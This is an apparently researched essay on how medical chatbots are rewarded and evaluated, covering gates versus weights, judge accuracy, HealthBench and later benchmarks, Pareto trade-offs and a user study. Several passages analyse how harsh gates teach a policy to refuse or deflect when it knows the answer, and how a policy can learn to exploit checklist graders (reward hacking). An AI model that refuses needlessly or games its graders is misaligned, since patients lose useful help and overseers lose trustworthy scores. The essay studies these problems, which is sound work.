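A refusal makes few claims, so it rarely violates a criterion. Whether the policy learns to refuse depends on how the gate scores a failed answer. Suppose a useful answer earns 0.6 if it passes, and a bare refusal always passes and earns 0.05. If a failed answer earns zero, refusing earns a higher average reward only when more than 92% of attempted answers fail. If failing instead subtracts 1.2 points, leaving a reward of −0.6, refusing earns more on average once more than 46% fail.

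With Alibaba's judge, the gate would fail 59% of ten-claim answers in which every claim was true. Fully true ten-claim answers would average 0.25 points if a failure scored zero, which is still better than refusing. With the 1.2-point penalty they would average −0.10, which is worse than refusing. When the judge is unreliable, the harsher gate therefore teaches the policy to refuse even when it knows the correct answer.

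OpenAI's credit for indirect help makes refusals more useful but also raises their reward. If "please ask your pharmacist, who can check your other medicines" scores 0.5 for helpfulness and is perfectly safe, its product is 0.5, close to B's 0.54. A small scoring error could then make the deflection win. Graders would have to give this credit only when a direct answer would be unsafe.

Another option is to count needless refusal as a violation, so that refusing no longer guarantees a pass. The vetoes in ProMedical's published examples cover false credentials and unauthorised diagnoses, but not needless refusals. Geng and colleagues warn that excessive blocking makes a model less useful, but they don't report how often their trained chatbot refused. The tests on illogical drug requests showed that fine-tuning can make a model seriously over-cautious.

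### Which criteria suit a gate?

Impersonating a doctor is a strong candidate for a gate. Useful detail can't excuse it, and the policy can always leave out the false claim without making the advice worse. A checker can also look for specific wording, such as "one of my patients". ProMedical vetoed a fertility answer for this phrase, even though it had earned several bonuses.

A ban on diagnosis is less suitable as a gate, because small differences in wording can decide whether an answer passes. ProMedical gives the example of a 35-year-old woman with severe abdominal pain and raised pancreatic enzymes. An answer saying that she "most likely" has acute pancreatitis passed, but one that called the diagnosis almost certain and said the enzymes confirmed it was vetoed. Doctors can normally make this diagnosis from typical pain and markedly raised enzymes, so the rejected answer may well have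 been right.

The rejected answer also claimed that mortality without treatment approaches 100%, which is almost certainly a gross exaggeration, since most cases of acute pancreatitis are mild. The rubric vetoed the answer for its confident tone but not for this more serious medical error, and even gave it a bonus for its detail on mortality.

Missing warnings are dangerous enough to justify a gate. An answer to the warfarin question that never mentions bleeding should fail, whatever else it contains. But Alibaba's generated rubrics did little better than chance on medical risks. Until such rubrics become more reliable, a developer could reserve the gate for warnings that a physician has written or approved, and weight the rest.

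General medical accuracy matters at least as much, but the available judges make too many mistakes for a gate. To keep mistaken vetoes of ten-claim answers below 5%, a judge could reject no more than about one true claim in 200. Alibaba's judge rejects about one in 12, so a weight is safer. If each rejected claim lowered the reward by 0.05 points, an answer with ten true claims would lose about 0.04 points on average, whereas a gate would remove its whole reward more than half the time.

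## How can anyone tell whether the balance is right?

Judging whether a medical chatbot balances honesty, helpfulness and content compliance well requires evidence from outside the training loop, because training pushes the reward up whether or not the answers improve. The easiest check is whether each score agrees with experts' judgments. Tests of the trained model, comparisons of different weights and trials with users take more work but measure more directly what matters to patients.

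### Do the scores agree with experts?

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs of answers that experts have already ranked, and count how often it prefers the answer the experts preferred. Guessing would give 50%. The overall score depends heavily on which questions are in the test. Xu and colleagues' helpfulness reward model scored 0.74 on causes of disease and 0.57 on precautions. If these are shares of correctly ranked pairs, a test with 80% of its questions on causes and 20% on precautions would give about 71%, and the reverse mix about 60%.

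The result also depends on how different the answers are, because the same model is weakest on answers of middling quality. If it ranks 90% of easy pairs and 60% of close pairs correctly, it would score 84% on a test where 80% of the pairs are easy and 66% on one where only 20% are. The lower figure is a better guide to training, because GRPO often compares close answers.

Each kind of question also needs enough pairs. Distinguishing 57% from guessing at the usual 5% significance level takes about 200 pairs on precautions alone. Rarer dangers, such as overdoses in infants, would need their own set.

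Alibaba's rubrics are just as uneven. They produced 2.00 correct rankings for every mistake when the problem was a missing closing summary, but 1.25 when it was medical risk. The ratio was 0.42 for redundant paragraphs, so the rubrics scored the more repetitive answer higher in about 71% of pairs. Xu and colleagues conclude that rubrics have to be used alongside other reward models.

#### Judges on a shared test

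Figures from different developers are hard to compare because each developer, like ProMedical's team, uses its own test. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a common test, *Med-RewardBench*, for models that judge answers about medical images. It has 1,026 questions covering 13 organ systems. The team kept only questions that fewer than three of five small models could answer, then collected answers from 12 larger models and picked two of these at random for each question. Three general practitioners chose the better answer on accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness, creativity, responsiveness and overall quality.

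The team then had 32 models make the same choices. Among open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, agreement with the doctors ranged from 51% to 65%. HuatuoGPT-Vision, a model made for medicine, did little or no better than chance, so medical training alone doesn't produce a good judge. Fine-tuning on examples of judging helped substantially. The models date from 2025 or earlier and the questions are about images, so current text judges may do much better.

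The doctors' labels have a weakness too. Ding and colleagues checked 84 uncertain cases and report that at least two of the three doctors agreed on every one. But if each doctor had to choose between two answers, at least two would always agree, even if they all chose at random. The benchmark also has a dimension for creativity but none for safety.

Even perfect agreement on every dimension wouldn't show that the weights are right. When one answer is both more accurate and clearer, any positive weights will give it the higher total reward. Only pairs in which the dimensions conflict can test the balance. A developer could collect such pairs, for example a complete answer with a small error and a shorter one with none, and check whether the total reward favours the answer physicians prefer.

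### Does the trained model improve on an independent test?

The best-known test of open-ended health answers is OpenAI's HealthBench. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries to develop the test's 5,000 conversations. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, with positive points for good content and negative points for harmful or unhelpful content. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

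Suppose a conversation has three good criteria worth 10, 6 and 4 points, and one harmful criterion worth −8. An answer that meets the first two and makes the harmful mistake earns 8 of 20 points, or 40%. An answer that meets only the first earns 10 points, or 50%.

Each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, communication, context awareness and instruction following, so developers can see whether a gain in completeness came with a loss of accuracy. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) also describes HealthBench Consensus, a version limited to 34 high-impact criteria that physicians had validated repeatedly.

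Physicians decided how many points each HealthBench criterion was worth, so a chatbot with a higher score is closer to the balance they chose, which may not suit every patient. The average score also hides bad answers. The survey reports that worst-case performance was a third lower, and that models remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. This result is more reassuring if physicians agree with each other often.

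#### Training towards the test

Developers now train on checklists much like HealthBench's, which makes gains on HealthBench harder to interpret. If the same judge scores both the training answers and the test, any of the judge's mistakes that the policy has learned to exploit also raises its test score. Gunjal's main experiment had this weakness. Zhu and colleagues avoided it in ConRub-Med by using Qwen3-32B as the judge in training and GPT-4.1 in the test. They also searched their training data for questions from HealthBench Hard and found none.

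The table compares their four-billion-parameter model with the three models used to propose its rubrics. MedXpertQA and MedMCQA contain medical exam questions, and PubMedQA contains questions about research papers.

| Model | HealthBench Hard | MedXpertQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConRub-Med before training | 6.3 | 16.6 | 57.5 | 76.4 |
| ConRub-Med after training | 39.0 | 17.0 | 59.1 | 71.8 |
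| GPT-5 Mini | 37.7 | 45.1 | 80.6 | 73.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 46.2 | 84.1 | 73.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.6 | 37.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

On HealthBench Hard, the small model overtook all three models that had written its checklists. Its exam scores barely changed, and its score on PubMedQA fell.

Rubric training may have taught the model something that exams don't measure, such as including the warnings a patient needs. The model may also have learned what checklist graders reward. Length alone doesn't explain the result, since the final version wrote the shortest answers of the versions compared. Switching to another language model as judge can't resolve the question, because both judges may miss the same problems. Physicians could help by comparing answers from before and after training without knowing which was which.

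The training reward can't show whether the balance is right either, because the checklist can't distinguish between answers that all earn perfect scores. All eight answers in a group earned perfect scores about 1.8% of the time during the first pass through the questions, and 6.6% of the time by the third.

Zhu and colleagues also point out that their earlier runs, which scored each item as satisfied or not, had lower medical scores than runs that penalised wrong claims, despite reaching higher rewards (about 0.79 versus 0.75). They read this as a sign of reward hacking, but the two rewards use different scales. An answer with eight items right, one missing and one wrong scores 0.8 on the first scale and 0.7 on the second, so the gap could arise without hacking.

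#### HealthBench's successors

HealthBench no longer separates current models well. *InclusionMed* (2026), from a collaboration that reviews medical benchmarks, reran it on eight models, ranging from GPT-6 Astra to a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8. The standard deviation of their scores was at most 4 points, so the team left HealthBench out of its index. The smaller models may really be almost as good as the larger ones at these conversations, or many developers may have trained towards the same kind of checklist.

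The index instead includes OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help. Its scoring adjusts for length, so padding an answer should raise its score less. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that, at launch, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 without it, while physicians' own answers scored 43.7.

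*OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) notes that OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it. About a third of the examples came from physicians trying to expose models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations were over-represented by a factor of 3.5. The scores therefore don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use.

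The InclusionMed team ran newer models on the same test and split the results by the kind of expertise each question required:

| Model | Patient communication | Clinical decisions | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.4 | 52.8 | 51.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 78.3 | 57.5 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.4 | 51.2 | 21.0 |

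All ten of the index's leading models scored higher on communication than on clinical decision-making. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored close to GPT-6 Astra on communication but 26 points lower on safety and ethics. An answer from such a model may sound like good care without being safe. The lowest safety scores may partly reflect blocking by providers' safety filters, because the team counted an answer as a failure if it was still blocked after repeated attempts.

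Here too, some judges come from the same company as the models they grade, which is a concern. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lead the index's reasoning category, which combines HealthBench Professional with a set of diagnostic cases. GPT-5.4 grades HealthBench Professional and GPT-6.1 Sol grades the diagnostic cases, so Sol grades some of its own answers. On tasks that require actions or finished work, where programs do some of the checking, Astra scored 36.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.1. OpenAI's models may reason better than they act, but a judge from another company would make the reasoning scores easier to trust.

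#### Tests have to combine scores too

A benchmark that reports a single score needs weights, just as a reward does. *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, gives 6 points for passing one of its safety criteria, takes off 5 for failing it, and takes off 1 for a formatting fault. These weights are meant to stop a dangerous but well-formatted answer from scoring well. But the benchmark rescales raw scores, which run from −58 to 92, to percentages, so an answer that failed only that safety criterion would still score 93%.

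Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, tried a threshold instead. Their benchmark, from Alibaba, has 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 equally weighted criteria. They object that an average gives credit to answers that satisfy a few scattered criteria and omit the important ones. In their measure, an answer that meets $s$ criteria earns

$$\frac{\max(0,\; s - 9)}{21}$$

so it gets nothing below 10 criteria and full marks at 30. Across 11 models, the average share of criteria met ranged from 39.6% to 52.1%, while the threshold score ranged from 17.8% to 32.9%.

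Because of the threshold, an erratic chatbot can outscore a steady one that meets the same number of criteria on average. Suppose one chatbot meets 15 criteria in every answer, while another meets 5 in half its answers and 25 in the rest. The steady chatbot scores 29% and the erratic one 38%, although half of the erratic one's answers fall below the threshold. The share of answers that meet at least 10 criteria would be a better measure of reliability, at 100% for the steady chatbot and 50% for the erratic one.

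Zheng and colleagues set the threshold from answers that physicians wrote to 285 of the cases. These answers met 10.2 criteria on average, with a median of 9, so at least half would have scored zero. A checklist can include much more than a working physician would write. WHBench's experts averaged 94 words per answer, compared with 200 to 500 for typical models. A reward based on such a checklist may favour a thoroughness that few patients need.

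### What happens when the weights change?

The most direct way to study a balance is to vary it. A developer could train fresh copies of the same starting model at nine settings, with honesty given from 10% to 90% of the total weight, using the same questions and the same amount of training each time. Independent tests would score every copy on honesty and helpfulness. The copies that no other copy beats on both would give an estimate of the Pareto front. With three runs at each setting to measure chance differences, this would take 27 runs.

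The tests must be independent of the reward models used in training. If those same models score the trained copies of the policy, the Pareto front shows only how well the policy can score on them.

Scores for existing chatbots can illustrate the last step. For HealthBench Professional, *InclusionMed* lists how many of the weighted criteria on safety and on actionability (advice that the reader can act on) each model met:

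| Model | Safety | Actionability | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 75.8% | 89.1% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.1% | 86.2% | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.7% | 75.7% | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80.8% | 74.3% | No, Opus 5.5 is better on both |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.8% | 85.1% | No, Argon and Opus 5.5 are better on both |

Opus 5.5 also beats the five models other than Argon and Astra on both measures. It scores 5.3 points higher than Argon on safety and 2.9 lower on actionability. Astra scores only 0.6 points higher than Opus on safety, which may be noise, and 10.5 lower on actionability. If the two weights add up to 1, Opus has the highest total for any safety weight between about 0.35 and 0.95, so people who disagree a good deal about how much safety should count could still agree on choosing it.

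These models come from different companies and differ in more than their reward weights, so the table can't show how changing a weight would affect any of them.

Being on the front also means less as the number of dimensions grows. When the same comparison uses all eight kinds of criteria, six of the ten models are on the front. One is Qwen3.8 Max, which meets only 64.8% of the safety criteria. It is on the front because every model that beats it on the other seven kinds scores lower on adapting advice to the patient's circumstances, where it leads Opus 5.5 by 0.2 points.

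Xu and colleagues say their experiments with Alibaba's medical model reveal Pareto-optimal trade-offs, where improving one score means lowering another. The main text compares several training schemes and a few individual weights, but it doesn't map the full range of these trade-offs. Meta's experiment with "Love" reactions came closer by testing three weights, though on a general chatbot. Each increase in weight brought more Love reactions and a lower helpfulness score, so none of the three versions was better than another on both measures. The developers still had to decide how much helpfulness to give up for more Love reactions.

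### Do people decide better?

All these tests grade text, but a chatbot is useful only if it helps people make better decisions. Physicians graded Alibaba's answers in the blind comparison of 100 difficult cases, and the company measured completion and clicks in its live test, but neither shows what people did about their health.

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this in a randomised study, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever sources they liked.

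| Who handled the scenario | Relevant condition named | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The language models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. The models could usually recognise the condition from a full written description, but most of that ability was lost in conversation. A user may leave out the symptom that matters, or receive several suggestions and pick the wrong one. A reward that scores single answers to complete questions can't detect either problem.

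Bean and colleagues also found that neither medical exam scores nor conversations with simulated patients predicted the failures. Developers who train against simulated patients, as the Baichuan team does, may therefore miss such failures.

The study is limited because the participants were imagining an illness and the models date from 2024. It also compared having a chatbot with not having one, so it can't show whether more weight on honesty or on helpfulness would have led to better decisions.

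It does suggest that asking good questions and giving one clear recommendation deserve more credit than they usually get. Current models still have trouble asking good questions. In the InclusionMed team's results, criteria on gathering and clarifying information had the lowest median of the eight kinds, at 66.1%, and seven of the ten models did worst on them.

Existing benchmarks are poorly suited to finding such failures. Of the 388 the team reviewed, only 79 involved several rounds of conversation. None of the five in its index was designed mainly to test the help given to patients and the public.

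### Who should set the balance?

Physicians are well placed to judge the balance because they know which omissions are dangerous, but they often disagree even about whether an answer meets a written criterion. Zheng and colleagues had two groups of physicians judge the same 82,500 yes-or-no questions about answers from 11 models. The groups' agreement, measured by macro-F1, averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 depending on which model wrote the answers. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" and equals 1 when two sets of labels match perfectly. Both groups judged about half the criteria to be met, so an average of 0.77 means they disagreed on roughly 23% of the questions.

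Much of the disagreement concerned plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or who shouldn't take a medicine. Experience may also have mattered, since 80 of the 90 physicians in the first group were residents, while those in the second were more senior.

An automatic judge doesn't remove the disagreement. GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the two groups. A small judge trained on physicians' labels agreed with each group (0.84 and 0.81) more closely than the groups agreed with each other. That makes it a good stand-in for a typical physician, but where physicians are divided, its label can match only some of them.

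These disagreements are about whether an answer meets a standard. How much each standard should count is partly a matter of values, and medical training doesn't settle it. In the earlier triage example, counting a missed emergency as 49 times as harmful as a needless hospital trip meant advising the trip when the chance of an emergency exceeded 2%. A physician who puts the ratio at 9 would advise it only above 10%, so two physicians could agree about the patient's risk and still give different advice.

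Patients have a strong claim to decide how to weigh false alarms against missed emergencies, since they bear the consequences of both. They also know whether advice is clear and whether they can follow it. But their clicks are a poor substitute for their considered views, because liking a reassuring answer doesn't mean agreeing to receive a false one. Asking patients how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed emergency would be more informative.

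Developers know best what training can achieve, and someone has to choose the numbers that set the balance before training starts. But developers also want users to return, and the signals they use to predict this, such as heart reactions at Meta or completion rate at Alibaba, can rise while the medical advice gets worse.

Regulators can set limits that a company can't trade away for popularity. But so far, rules such as California's ban on posing as a doctor cover only a small part of the balance. Regulators also can't write a checklist for every question, and a detailed rule may go out of date when a guideline changes.

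The balance may also have to differ between countries. Of the 338 tasks in *InclusionMed*'s index with an identifiable location, 318 were set in the United States. Advice to "call your primary care doctor" is less useful where patients choose a hospital department themselves, as they often do in China. A developer who tuned the weights on these tests would adopt American assumptions about what makes an answer helpful.
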